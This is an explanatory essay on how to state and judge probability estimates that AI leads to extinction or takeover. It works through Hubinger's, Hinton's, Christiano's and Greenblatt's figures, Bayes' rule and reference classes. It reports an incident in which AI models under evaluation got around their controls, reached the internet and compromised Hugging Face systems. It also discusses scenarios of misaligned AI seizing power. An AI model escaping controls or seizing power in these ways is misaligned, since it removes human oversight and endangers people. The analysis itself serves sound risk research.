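# Estimating the odds that the transition to superintelligence goes well, and judging such estimates

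## The numbers people give and what they mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In the minimal sense, the transition to it goes well if humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. Stricter definitions also require that future to be good. Most people who give a number give their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. But definitions of doom vary. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

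### The September 2026 controversy

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had reportedly spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, nearly all of it at OpenAI. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He gave no probability in the thread, which Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes at length. He wrote instead that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He also wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they expected someone less careful to get there first.

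The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. He rated the risk from existing models as low, but in a follow-up quoted in Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he said he was worried about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement",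 in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within the week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Similar earlier warnings drew far fewer. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Politicians responded to Coxon's post within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. On 9 September the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. He said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't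 Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

Others were angry at the warnings or thought them baseless. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%. Hinton disputes this figure in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

The basic argument for danger has two parts. First, a system built to achieve whatever goal it has may derive subgoals, and getting rid of people could be one of them, as Hinton says in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Second, if the system is far more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to stop it. Most doubters reject one of these parts. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. Others expect progress to be gradual enough for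 developers to make each generation safe.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, long held the second, more hopeful view. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

### Who has said what

In October Hinton gave a range of 10–20% over the coming decades in an interview with the Guardian, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The same month Business Today quoted a much higher figure from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on alignment. Set beside older figures, the statements look like this:

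| Who | When | Wording | Horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | ">10%" that AI kills all humans | Next decade | Newport |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 9 September 2026 | 10% that AI kills all humans is "not an unreasonable estimate" | A decade | NDTV Profit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% that AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Nate Soares | October 2026 | "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" | A decade | Business Today |
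| Jensen Huang | 2026 | 0% that AI destroys the world | By 2030 | NDTV Profit |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | No date given | Around 20% | None given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | No date given | 99.99% | None given | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No date given | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None given | Axios |

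These people are answering different questions. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover outcomes that nearly everyone survives, and a figure without a time horizon may refer to ten years or to all of the future. Taken together, Hinton's two statements, made a month apart, imply that at least half of the total risk of extinction falls in the first ten years (10% within a decade, out of 10–20% over several decades). He may believe that, but more probably he was not being so exact. Outlets also change the wording when they retell it. For example, the 10–20% he gave to NDTV was for "catastrophic harm".

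### Frequencies and degrees of belief

An insurer who says that one house in a thousand burns down each year has counted houses and fires. Many people assume that an expert's percentage also comes from counting. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that Hubinger's 10% has no such basis, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Huang made the same complaint about Hinton, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026).

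Hinton told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," and he called such numbers people's gut feeling. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, adding that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. But he also said in the BBC interview, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. His guess therefore excludes Huang's figure but leaves open whether 10% or 20% is nearer the truth.

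A number like this is a degree of belief, or subjective probability. Bets are the usual way to define it precisely. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who would buy the ticket for anything under $10 and sell it for anything over $10 assigns the event a probability of 10%. The event need not have happened before. People hold and act on such beliefs about elections, lawsuits and the outcome of a particular operation.

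Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a loan can serve the same purpose. The person who expects extinction takes $100 now and repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a lender and borrower who both put the probability of extinction at *p* would agree on a repayment of 100/(1 − *p*) dollars: about $111 at Hubinger's 10%, $200 at 50%, and $1 million at Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Over ten years, the extra $11 is equivalent to about one percentage point of interest a year. A sincere belief in a 10% risk would therefore barely change how someone borrows or saves, so it is a mistake to call Hubinger insincere for having a pension, as he presumably does.

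Larger probabilities ought to affect people's behavior more. Soares says that he has put nothing into his retirement account for about a decade. That fits his figure, but he has done this since he left Google for MIRI, so it does little to explain why he now says "more than 50%" rather than 30% or 80%. Coxon's choice was costlier. He told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Choices like these are decent evidence that a person believes what he says, but they don't show whether the belief is right.

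### Conditional probability, odds and Bayes' rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Christiano's warning is conditional. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently *if* they build it without more robust alignment. He could firmly believe this and still think the overall risk is moderate, if he expects alignment to improve or the building to stop. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and extinction in that period a 20% chance if it does arrive, has a ten-year extinction estimate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% (taking the risk without superintelligence as negligible). A colleague who is certain it will arrive in that time, but puts the risk given arrival at 10%, reports the same total while disagreeing about both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

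Odds express a probability as a ratio of the chance for to the chance against. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 50% is 1 to 1, and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1. The form is useful because it makes learning from evidence a matter of one multiplication, known as Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that developers will fail to keep control of superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got around their controls, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the reader thinks such an incident is twice as probable if developers eventually lose control as if they keep it, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the new odds are 2 to 4, or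 a probability of 33%.

The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about the likelihood ratio. Hinton treats the incident as a stark warning because, a few years ago, people regarded agents that escape and talk among themselves as fantasy. Newport attributes the summer's attacks to a narrow kind of system, one that has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision. On his account, such a system would cause trouble whether or not superintelligence is controllable. That brings the ratio closer to 1, the value at which the evidence doesn't change the odds.

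The 110 million views should get a likelihood ratio of 1 or very near it, because false warnings can spread as easily as true ones. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. The public had also turned against data centres earlier in the year, so Coxon found an audience that Leike and Sharma had lacked.

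The same reasoning applies to motives. Hinton notes that Huang sells chips and has a large financial interest in nobody slowing down. Some critics called Hubinger's post fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If a person would say the same thing whatever the truth, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, whether it reassures or alarms. The charge that someone is speaking out of self-interest still needs evidence in each case. A chip maker can be sincere, and telling the public that your company has no plan for controlling its future product probably doesn't help sell its shares.

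Under Bayes' rule, odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence, so someone who literally held Huang's figure of 0% could never learn that it was wrong. Geo News reports his view as "virtually no chance", which is far more defensible but could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

### Calibration

Gold's complaint about the missing record is about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days, she is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of them. Rain on any one of those days doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, but if it rains on 60, listeners should treat her 10% as closer to 30%.

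Extinction can happen at most once, and a decade of survival would be only weak evidence for one estimate over another. If Hubinger's figure is taken as exactly 10% and Soares's as exactly 50%, survival to 2036 has a probability of 90% on the first view and 50% on the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in Hubinger's favour. Judging how far to trust either man therefore requires looking at his forecasts on questions that have already been resolved and at the reasoning behind his number.

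Most of the public statements come without that reasoning. GDN Online observed that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out, and readers can't correct a percentage given without reasons. Making an estimate that other people can check takes more work, and is best done in a fixed order. The forecaster first states the question, including its outcome, time horizon and conditions. The forecaster then estimates the odds from past events, from the steps that would have to occur on the way to disaster, and from surveys and panels of people who have thought about the question. The answers will disagree, so someone has to combine them and then test the result for faults that can be found before the outcome is known. The last step is to use the estimate in a decision, though some critics hold that nobody should use such numbers in decisions at all.

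## Stating the question precisely

Before making an estimate, a forecaster has to settle which outcome the number is for, by what date, under what conditions, and whether a good result counts if people got it by luck. Few of the percentages in the news come with all four, so comparing two people's figures may not show whether they agree.

### The outcome

Even a question about extinction needs a threshold. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, counted a human population under 5,000 as extinction. It asked separately about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humans within five years. Such a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. For example, a pandemic designed with AI's help could kill a billion people and still leave plenty of survivors to rebuild.

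In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures he gave in Toronto in November, Christiano (2026) uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count it as a takeover even if everyone lived.

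Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines takeover more narrowly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He requires that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and he excludes cases where they gain it through deals with humans that they largely honor. On his definition, humanity could gradually trade away control and end up permanently powerless without a takeover. That would still be disempowerment, which is the hardest of these outcomes to define. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, for example, one respondent would not call it disempowerment if present-day humans were gone but their considered preferences still had a major influence.

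The broadest outcome is a future far worse than it could have been. This includes extinction and takeover, but also a permanent dictatorship whose rulers have perfectly obedient AI.

### From takeover to extinction

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said in 2026 that he puts AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would happen next, and Greenblatt's guess is that a takeover leads to human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these give

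0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

So a journalist could fairly report either that Shlegeris sees a one-in-three chance of AI seizing the world or that he sees a 9% chance of it wiping out humanity. A third number is the chance that a randomly chosen person dies because of a takeover. Greenblatt expects that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average across the ways it could go, so this chance is about 0.35 × 0.5, or 18%.

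The 9% is the chance of a takeover by 2036 that leads to extinction by 2336 at the latest, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. He expects most of the deaths within a few years but thinks that full extinction may take considerably longer. Evan Hubinger's ">10%" is for everyone dying within the decade, so he is the more pessimistic of the two about extinction, although Greenblatt's 35% sounds much worse than 10%.

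The 25% conversion factor is disputed. Greenblatt reasons that AIs with total power and no interest in humans would kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so even a very slight motive to do so could be enough. He gives about an 85% chance that such a motive exists, either because the AIs care a little about people or because someone they trade with does. He then allows about a 20% chance that the motive doesn't help, for instance because rival AIs are racing to expand their industry. The chance that such a motive saves people is therefore roughly 70%. After some adjustments, he gets a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. The rest of his 25% comes from AIs that want people dead and from killing during the takeover itself.

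One commenter under the post accepts most of this structure but puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, mainly because a takeover probably wouldn't have happened if training had instilled real concern for humans. On his numbers, at least 85% of takeovers would lead to extinction, so Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would imply about a 30% chance of extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects to the middle of Greenblatt's distribution. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back rather than let expanding industry kill them.

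Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reasons from past events and also finds AI control of the world far more probable than extinction, though he calls his analysis rough. Others put the two probabilities much closer together. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so at least three-quarters of the doom he foresees is extinction by that date. Readers would have much less to guess if people who publish takeover estimates also published the factor for converting them to extinction estimates.

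### Christiano's breakdown of 2023

In the spring of 2023 Christiano said on a podcast that there was "maybe" a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. In the same interview, which Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) covered, he said there was up to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Some people misread the figures, so he published separate answers to the different questions. In those answers, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

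| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build, 7% by smarter systems that those go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other ways |

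The podcast's "10–20%" corresponds to the 11% in the second row, and its "50-50" to the 46% in the third. A headline writer could have called either figure his p(doom).

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. A difference between 20% and 22% is therefore not meaningful. The difference between 11% and 46% is too large to be explained by this day-to-day variation, and it comes entirely from the choice of outcome. Only the 15% estimate, for takeover by systems that people build, had much to do with his work, and he advised against deferring even to that.

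### Survival and a good future

The chance that things go well can be much lower than 100% minus the probability of extinction, though people often treat the two as equal. Christiano, for example, gave a 20% chance that most humans die, which leaves 80%, but only a 54% chance that humanity has not messed up its future. The 26-point difference covers cases in which most people live through the first ten years but the future is ruined anyway.

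The shortcut also counts cases in which nobody builds superintelligence as good transitions. The forecaster mentioned earlier got 10% for extinction by multiplying a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years by a 20% chance of extinction if it does. The shortcut turns this into a 90% chance of a good transition, but 50 of those 90 percentage points come from cases in which superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. The chance of a good transition within ten years is at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and it is lower if humanity survives but loses control in some of the remaining cases.

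So far "good" has meant only that nothing irreparable happens. In his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity could avoid every such disaster and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have. He and the researcher Fin Moorhouse have also listed problems besides AI takeover that rapid progress in AI would raise. A small group might use AI to seize power, people might mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds, and early decisions about resources in space might be impossible to undo.

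MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does, on a scale where 100% is roughly the best future humanity could achieve. If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is worth 10%, the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10%, whereas making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

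MacAskill justifies a second factor as low as 10% by arguing that a great future probably requires many things to go right together, so one serious moral mistake could lose most of the value. If there were five such things, and a typical civilisation got half of the available value on each, it would end up with 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the total possible value. Someone who thinks that peace, freedom and plenty are most of what matters will reject the multiplication, and with it the low figure. I doubt that forecasting can settle this disagreement, because it is about ethics. The scale is also relative, so a future worth 10% of the best one could still be far better to live in than the present, and most people would be surprised to hear it called a failure. A forecaster who uses a strict definition should therefore say whether "good" means better than today or close to the best attainable.

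Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world* (2020) is a forecasting question about a world with "radically smarter-than-human" AI. The forecast stood at 50% in October 2025, with 451 forecasters. The title does not specify whether a prosperous dictatorship would count as "positive", or how the question resolves if nobody has built such an AI by the closing date of 1 January 2300. The other 50% is therefore not a p(doom). The distant closing date also means that none of the forecasters will find out whether they were right. On a related Metaculus question, forecasters gave only a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe, if there is one, would cut the population by 95% or more. They evidently think most such catastrophes would fall well short of extinction.

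### Horizon, condition and luck

The same forecasters can give very different probabilities for different horizons. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The last figure is about 200 times the first. Some horizons are measured from an event instead of set by a date. Christiano's breakdown, for example, uses "within ten years of powerful AI", which becomes a date only when combined with a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives in 2045 and kills everyone in 2054, the extinction falls within Christiano's horizon, though a forecast of extinction "by 2050" would have been wrong.

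The conditions attached to an estimate can change it just as much. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that people build at 15%, taking into account that people would try to prevent it. He said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort. He added that "no effort" was not a fully coherent condition, because it is hard to separate regulation from the voluntary measures companies take to make a good product.

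Christiano gave the 50% in reply to a commenter who had put the risk above 95% if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano thought part of the disagreement was real, but the commenter then explained that he meant that whatever people tried would turn out to be insufficient. That condition comes close to assuming the disaster, so a very high estimate follows almost automatically. Conditions such as "if someone builds superintelligence", "if progress is fast" and "if policy stays as it is" don't have this problem, because an observer could check each of them before knowing the outcome.

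The question should also define "handled well", which can mean that developers and governments act competently, or only that the result is good. Developers might skip the precautions and find that their system is harmless, or do everything reasonable and still fail. Lucky escapes should count when estimating whether the outcome will be good for humanity, but not when judging the institutions.

### What Christiano has said since

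Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation on 9 September 2026, that AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months or might take several years. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In Toronto on 9 November, he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years but gave no overall figure. He said the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if the industry built AI as quickly and easily as it could, and that he hoped the real probability was much lower.

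A week later he put the odds of takeover within the next year at about 10%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the odds near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. He also gave "maybe 20 percent" to the broader possibility that, within a year, misaligned AI keeps people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved, or have suffered collateral damage.

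His one-year estimate went from 4% to 10% in two months, and some of that rise probably reflects a real change in his view. Over the same period, according to Infobae, he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds. If the risk grew in proportion, it would rise from 4% to only a little over 5%. The rest of the increase could come from other evidence, from the change of wording from "loss of control" to "takeover", or from the day-to-day variation he warned about in 2023.

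His conditional estimate has hardly changed. In 2023 he gave 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, and in 2026 he gives even odds if everyone builds as fast as possible. These conditions are similar but not identical. His view of how soon a takeover could happen seems to have changed most.

### How the meaning changes in retelling

The coin flip lost its condition within days. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved*, opened by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds available for averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had offered it as the odds on the most reckless path, and had not attached it to the next year. Wilkins also had him warning that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months". Christiano's remark was about what would eventually kill most people in the room, and he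 set no date. (A cause of death can be the most likely one at well under 50%, since it only has to beat heart disease and the other candidates one at a time.)

Sympathetic listeners make the same mistake. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the lectures in Christiano, first states the condition correctly, saying the risk is perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions. But by the end of the same sentence he talks of driving the risk "down from 50%", as if 50% were the actual risk.

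Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but some reports of his estimate describe a different outcome. One Axios article of 9 September 2026 repeated his words, while another from the same day gave his estimate as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". A post by the Forecasting Research Institute reported it as a 25% chance of extinction. Amodei may think that most of the really bad outcomes involve extinction, but the quotation doesn't show that. With Greenblatt's conversion factor, a 25% chance of takeover would mean about a 6% chance of extinction.

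Hubinger put the risk at 10% "within the next decade", but some press pieces changed this to "by 2030". The confusion probably comes from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* also quotes. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only about 4% falls before the end of 2030. A reader who takes the 10% as a forecast for 2030 and assumes that the same yearly risk continues would get about 22% for the full ten years, roughly double what Hubinger wrote.

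### A sentence to fill in

An estimate is harder to distort when one sentence contains all of its parts:

> "As of [date], and assuming [condition], I estimate a [number] probability that [outcome, with a checkable threshold] happens by [date]. I [do / do not] count good results due to luck."

Someone who shares the views of Shlegeris and Greenblatt might write: "As of November 2026, I think there is a 35% chance that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by the end of 2036, and a 9% chance that they do so and every human is dead as a result within 300 years. Both estimates assume that governments and companies respond about as I expect. I count an outcome as avoided even if we avoid it by luck."

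## Starting from past events

After stating the question, a forecaster can start from similar past cases. She chooses a set of them, called a reference class, and uses the share in which the outcome occurred as her starting probability. She then adjusts that probability for the ways in which the new case differs.

Psychologists call this taking the outside view. If a builder has a detailed plan for finishing a kitchen in six weeks, but nearly all the neighbours waited three months for theirs, the homeowner should expect to wait about three months. The method works best with many past cases that closely resemble the new one. Nobody has built a superintelligence before, so any class of past events resembles it only loosely, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that no suitable class exists. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several anyway,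 partly because people are bad at guessing small probabilities without something to compare them to.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose people have raised 20 serious alarms that some invention would end humanity, and none of the inventions did. The raw frequency is 0/20, or zero. But two alarms without an extinction would also give zero, and two escapes are hardly grounds for certainty. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace met the same problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession, with extinctions as the failures, is:

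probability of failure next time = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

Twenty alarms with no extinction give 1/22, or about 4.5%, and 200 give 1/202, or about 0.5%. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, *p*, and that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the first trial. After *n* trials without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the weighted average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2).

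The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing relevant except the track record. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. A forecaster using Laplace's rule would expect it to stand for roughly another month, which is absurd because everyone knows that buildings usually last for decades.

With no trials at all, the rule gives 1/2, so someone who applied it to the first alarm would have had to give humanity even odds. Davidson ran into the same difficulty in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* when estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. If each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial, Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in the first year. It also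 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

Davidson's remedy is to make the forecaster state the probability for the first trial. In the simplest version of his method, if that probability is 1/*X*, then after *n* trials in which the event didn't happen, the probability for the next trial is 1/(*X* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson favoured values from 100 to 1,000, partly because he thought an ambitious goal of a serious scientific field deserved at least a 5% chance within 50 years. Raising *X* from 2 to 300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. After allowing for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power, he reached a final estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored how good AI systems already were, so a reader in 2026 has a great deal of evidence to add.

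Davidson was forecasting arrival, not danger, but the formula works just as well for alarms:

| Probability given to the first alarm | After 20 alarms without extinction | After 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.08% |

After 20 alarms, the highest estimate is still about 46 times the lowest, so most of the disagreement comes from what people assumed before they looked at the record. Surviving the first 20 alarms barely changes the estimate of someone who starts at 1 in 1,000. After 200 alarms, the highest estimate is about six times the lowest.

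### Counting inventions

There could have been 20 alarms or 200, depending on how they are counted. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile could be three alarms or one. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about how they would cause something like extinction. His published results imply about 81 such inventions, or nine if they are grouped into distinct categories. He also extrapolated from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction, which implies seven inventions.

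His formula for the starting probability, 1/(2*n* + 2), comes from another standard assumption of ignorance and gives roughly half of Laplace's answer. Over 50 years, the three counts give a 0.6%, 5.0% and 6.3% chance of extinction from a threatening new invention, compared with about 1.2%, 9% and 11% under Laplace's rule.

Superintelligence probably fits most obviously in this class, but the record is too short to rule out much. If each of the nine categories had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Some of the trials are unfinished, since nuclear weapons still exist, and the work of capable people may be the only reason some feared disasters didn't happen. Freitas-Groff himself thinks the figures are too high as starting points, because they leave out everything else known about how hard humans are to wipe out.

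### Other classes

His averages for extinction over 50 years differ by a factor of more than 1,000:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

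The first class is the basis for the common warning that superintelligence could treat humans as humans have treated other animals. About 50% of megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. The table's 67% is the share of genera, the next level of classification up. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

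Which of these numbers to use depends on whether superintelligence is more like a human or more like an average ape, and the argument for danger assumes that it is like a human. Humans also killed off 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. That difference is a reason for worry if one expects AI to improve abruptly. However, people have some influence over what an AI system is like, while mammoths had none over the humans who hunted them.

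Timing is another problem, because humans took thousands of years to do this. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would be as slow, which makes the risk over 50 years about zero. The other half goes to the assumption that AI would perform as many computations in those 50 years as all humans had, compressing human history into that period.

The class of alleged extinction threats includes asteroids, supernovae, climate change, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It fits if superintelligence is another threat that clever people argue could kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. That is hard to do by accident, but a superintelligence might do it on purpose or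 keep going until humans were extinct, so Freitas-Groff expects this class to give too low an estimate. The figures for this class also aren't true frequencies. The highest one comes from fitting a curve to the death tolls of small biological attacks and extending it to eight billion deaths.

The same method works even worse for the AI systems built so far. When he wrote, AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and no curve he tried fitted the data well. A normal distribution puts the chance of eight billion deaths at zero, while a Pareto distribution, in which extreme events are much more common, puts it as high as 0.01% a year. At that rate the risk over 50 years would be about 0.5%, so the 0.1% in his summary looks like the ten-year figure. Product defects are also a poor guide. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, but only 8% for a defect that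 could kill someone, and the chance that such a defect kills a particular owner is tiny.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species and then to the other alleged threats. His probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how he combines the classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%.

He also estimated the share of resources now available to humans that AI would control, and got averages of 16–26%. One of his reference classes is governments and corporations, which pool many minds and so are in a sense more intelligent than any person. US government spending, for example, is about 44% of GDP. The comparison is awkward because governments and corporations consist of people, and people often give them resources willingly. The estimate is also an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover. If AI ran most factories on their owners'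 orders, its share would rise without anyone losing control.

### How long humanity has lasted

Another starting point is how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including causes nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has lasted reduces the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

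A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.01% per decade, nearly a thousand times lower than Hubinger's 10%. But the calculation only covers risks that have stayed the same or fallen over those 200,000 years. Nobody had a computer for almost all of that time, so surviving it is no evidence that humans can survive superintelligence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear weapons to show how quickly a new technology can push extinction risk above the natural limit. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 in 1962, more than four times the natural limit of 1 in 14,000.

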